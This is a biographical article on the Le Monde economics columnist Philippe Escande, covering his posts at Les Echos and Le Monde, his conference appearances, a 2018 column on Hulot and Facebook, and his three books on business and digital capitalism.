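# Philippe Escande: career of the Le Monde economics columnist

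## Education and posts, from Les Echos to Le Monde

Philippe Escande is a French business journalist who comments on companies and the economy for the Paris daily Le Monde, where he writes the short column "Pertes & profits" ("Losses and profits"). His most recent dated title is *éditorialiste*, from his July 2024 speaker page for Les Rencontres Économiques, an annual economics conference in Aix-en-Provence. He was a columnist at the financial daily Les Echos until June 2012, before joining Le Monde.

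Emile and Robert Servan-Schreiber launched Les Echos in 1908 as Les Echos de l'Exportation, a four-page monthly that promoted the family's hardware and haberdashery export business. It became a daily about twenty years later. LVMH, the luxury group that owns the paper, says in its profile of Les Echos that it is the only printed French daily specialising in business news. Le Monde, founded in 1944, is a general national newspaper that covers economics among many other subjects. An *éditorialiste* (editorialist) at a French paper writes commentary under his or her own name. The job is distinct from reporting and from writing the unsigned leader, which gives the newspaper's own opinion.

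### Education and the years at Les Echos

Escande has a master's degree in biology from the "University of Paris", according to *Philippe Escande*, a speaker biography from the 2014 edition of Les Rencontres Économiques and the fullest account of his career. The biography doesn't date the degree, and the university's name does little to identify where he studied, because the French state broke up the old University of Paris around 1970 and several successor universities in the city teach biology.

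No published biography of Escande records how he went from a biology degree to business journalism. None lists a job before Les Echos or gives the date he joined the paper.

His work at Les Echos is better documented. He wrote a weekly column on business strategy and had a daily slot explaining the economy on the early-morning programme of Radio Classique, a national classical music station. The 2014 biography presents the radio slot as part of his work for Les Echos. The shorter biography on Polytechnique Insights, an online magazine from the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, lists the slot and the newspaper job without linking them, so it is unclear whether the broadcasts also stopped in June 2012.

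Both biographies give June 2012 as the end of Escande's time as a columnist at Les Echos. The two texts share much of their phrasing, including the same description of his degree, and probably go back to a single original, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, a journalist's own biography is usually right about such dates, and no other page contradicts this one.

### Titles at Le Monde

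The biographies do not give the date Escande joined Le Monde, his first title there, or the terms on which it hired him. The earliest dated page that places him at the paper is the 2014 biography, two years after he stopped writing for Les Echos. The biographies do not establish whether he went straight from one paper to the other, though he may well have.

By 2014 he was in charge of "Éco & entreprise", Le Monde's daily economics and business supplement, which is easy to confuse with the weekly supplement Le Monde Economie. According to Les Rencontres Économiques' biography *Antoine Reverchon*, Reverchon, a Le Monde journalist since 1997, headed the weekly from 2008 to 2012 and later coordinated the opinion pages of the daily section. Reverchon left the weekly and Escande arrived in the same year, 2012, but nothing connects the two moves.

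The 2016 version of Les Rencontres Économiques' *Philippe Escande* gives his title as "Columnist and editor Business section". This could be his 2014 job under another English name, with the column added, or a different job. The conference did not print the French title, which might have shown which it was.

Les Rencontres Économiques used the same English title in 2020, but its short summary of his earlier career was also unchanged from 2016, so the organisers may have carried the old entry forward. The 2020 page is therefore weak evidence that he was still editing the section that year.

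By December 2021, Escande's title no longer included "editor". The programme for an economics book event, Lire la Société's *23e Journée du Livre d'Économie* (2021), listed him as "Éditorialiste économique" (economics editorialist). The change from "columnist" to *éditorialiste* may only reflect translation, since "columnist" is a common English translation of the French word. But the loss of "editor" suggests that he stopped running the section between 2016 and the end of 2021 and kept writing commentary, though his title may have been shortened to fit the programme.

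In July 2024 he was plain "Éditorialiste", without the adjective. There is no reason to read a change of job into that.

His post in 2025 and 2026 is unconfirmed. Les Rencontres Économiques (2026) did not list him among the speakers for that July's conference, but his absence does not show whether he still works at Le Monde.

### Moderator and speaker

Besides writing, Escande has run and hosted the monthly meetings of Le Monde's economy club, according to an undated biography from Polytechnique Insights. The biography mentions a 2015 book of his, so it dates from that year or later. It is unclear when he took on the club or whether he still runs it.

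Escande has speaker pages for the 2014, 2016, 2020 and 2024 Rencontres économiques in Aix-en-Provence. The 2020 page lists him for one session, on 3 July at 16:25, but doesn't give its subject. Le Cercle des économistes, the association of economists that organises the event, says that entry is free and that more than 7,000 people attend, with nearly 400 speakers.

The 2024 appearance is the best documented. On 6 July he moderated a session on whether privatising research could help to spread innovation more widely. The question came from a pattern in research spending: companies account for about two thirds of it in France and in the European Union, while public money can bear risks that private investors avoid. Les Rencontres Économiques asked the panel what the state's role should then be. The speakers were

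- Yasmine Belkaid, head of the Institut Pasteur, the biomedical research institute;
- Nicolas Dubourg, head of ISALT;
- Norah Patten, a bioastronautics researcher at Réaltra Space Systems Engineering;
- Rafaèle Tordjman, founder and head of Jeito.

Sessions of this kind lasted about an hour, according to the 2024 programme of Les Rencontres Économiques, *Relier les mondes vers une réconciliation*. In that time, a moderator with four speakers can press each of them a little, and the job is closer to interviewing than to giving a talk.

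On 15 December 2021, Lire la Société, an association that promotes reading about economics and society, held its annual Journée du Livre d'Économie (Economics Book Day) at the finance ministry in Paris. The theme was how France and Europe could keep their independence. Escande was scheduled to hold a one-to-one exchange with Patrice Caine, chairman and chief executive of the defence and electronics group Thales. They had a ten-minute slot, from 14:20 to 14:30, between the opening speech by the finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, and the first round table. Lire la Société marked the timetable as subject to change, so the exchange may not have taken place as planned.

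Escande also wrote a one-page text for the event's booklet, "Quel destin pour la France ?" ("What destiny for France?"). He began with the presidential election due in April 2022 and described a country disoriented by three upheavals: climate change, the move to a digital society, and a shift in people's ties to work and to one another. In response, he recommended that people read economics in all its forms, to understand the world and help steer it.

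Escande's longest run of listed appearances is at the Entretiens Enseignants-Entreprises (Teacher-Business Meetings), a summer school for schoolteachers organised by the Institut de l'Entreprise, a think tank backed by French companies. Melchior, the institute's website of teaching material, lists him as a participant every year from 2016 to 2019, and in 2021, 2022 and 2024. It describes him only as a journalist at Le Monde and does not specify whether he spoke or moderated in a given year.

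The audience is wider than economics teachers. For the 2019 edition, Melchior (2019) invited teachers and school inspectors in economics and social sciences, management, history and geography, and the life, health and earth sciences. Themes have included Europe in 2016, companies in globalisation in 2018, and the environment, climate and biodiversity in 2022. According to Institut de l'Entreprise's *Les entreprises dans la mondialisation* (2018), the president of the École polytechnique, the head of the utility group Veolia and the education ministry's director of schools opened the 2018 event on 28 August.

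## The column, the books and the turn to technology and AI

On 30 August 2018 Escande's column "Pertes & profits" ran on the front page of "Éco & entreprise", Le Monde's business supplement. The other opinion column on that page, *Les routes de la soie sont bien gardées* (Lemaître, 2018), described the private Chinese security companies that guard their country's investments abroad.

It is unclear when Escande began writing "Pertes & profits", how often it appears or which colleagues also sign it. Les Rencontres Économiques did not mention the column in its 2014 biography of him, and neither did Polytechnique Insights in its later one.

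### A column from August 2018

Escande's piece that day was "Le dilemme de la croissance" ("The dilemma of growth"), labelled "Facebook-Hulot" above the headline. Nicolas Hulot, France's environment minister, had announced his resignation on the radio on 28 August. Le Monde finished the page the next morning, so Escande had about a day to write his response, which ran to five paragraphs and just under 500 words.

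Escande opens by comparing Hulot to a teal, a small duck, brought down just above the water in the bay of the Somme. The image is a dig at hunters, whom he calls the "trigger lobby". But he thinks Hulot's own ambition to change France's economic model was a worse trap. Escande writes that politicians had talked about sustainable development for more than 25 years but forgot about it whenever the choices became hard.

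He has some sympathy for them, because growth needs energy, and without growth a government can't give voters the safe and prosperous country they want. In a recession, people fight over how to share out what there is. He adds that the French government was never going to give up its nuclear programme or alienate farmers and rural France. He cites Germany as an example of the alternative. By his account, its move from nuclear power to renewables cost several hundred billion euros and led to more coal burning.

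Facebook appears only in the fourth paragraph. The company had announced that it would cover all its electricity needs with renewable energy by 2020. Escande approves, but thinks the pledge hides a more painful choice. To keep its recent promises on privacy, Facebook would have to change its business model, probably at the expense of growth. He asks whether it will, but does not answer.

Escande argues more generally that states and companies both have to choose between short-term demands and long-term aims. In support, he cites a speech to the employers' federation, Medef, in which the prime minister, Edouard Philippe, had just said that large companies should accept more responsibility in return for their enormous freedom. The column ends with Hulot's wish that everyone would give up the "Faustian" desire for a world without limits.

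The comparison is loose, since Hulot was worried about the environment and Facebook's problem was privacy, but it lets Escande move quickly from a minister's resignation to a company's business model. The column doesn't focus on a single company or deal, though one example is too few to establish his usual method.

### The three books

Escande's first listed book is *Les Pirates du capitalisme* ("The Pirates of Capitalism"), which Albin Michel published in 2008. It is about how investment funds were shaking up the markets. Polytechnique Insights lists no co-author, but he may have had one, because it also lists none for his 2015 book, which had two authors.

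*Le Grand Bestiaire des entreprises* ("The Great Bestiary of Companies") followed in 2009, published by Eyrolles. O'Reilly's online learning platform lists its subtitle as "70 stratégies passées au crible" ("70 strategies under scrutiny"). The book's subject is close to that of his weekly Les Echos column on business strategy, and it may draw on that column.

Escande wrote the third book, *Bienvenue dans le capitalisme 3.0* ("Welcome to Capitalism 3.0"), with Sandrine Cassini, also a business journalist. Albin Michel published it in October 2015. The book is mainly about digital companies, according to a summary on the school publisher Hatier's site for economics teachers. It presents Google, Uber, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Wikipedia as being at the forefront of a new industrial revolution, after those of steam and electricity.

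Much of the book is about work. Escande and Cassini warn that one job in three could disappear in the medium term, and that no profession is safe, including law, medicine, teaching and their own. They expect salaried employment and large organisations to be replaced. They also think privacy is ending, because states and companies can now find out everything about people's needs and desires. But they say digital technology also makes it easier to start a business, find work and become known. Hatier presents two possible outcomes, a market in which everything is for sale or a society that turns to exchange and sharing.

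The summary reads like publisher's copy. It is good evidence of the book's subject, but it gives no source for the forecast about jobs, and the forecast's "medium term" is too vague to check.

Les Rencontres Économiques still listed the 2015 book as his latest in 2020.

### Technology and AI

The 2015 book is the earliest clear sign of Escande's interest in technology. The titles of his first two books don't suggest this interest, although some of the 70 strategies may have been technology companies' strategies. Privacy came up again in the 2018 column, the earliest dated column on a digital company that can be confirmed as his. His 2021 text for the Economics Book Day also touched on the move to a digital society.

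None of this is about AI. Searches for his name alongside the AI developers Mistral and OpenAI, the semiconductor companies ASML and Nvidia, and data centres found no column by him, but they did not cover Le Monde's own archive, so he may well have written columns on these subjects.
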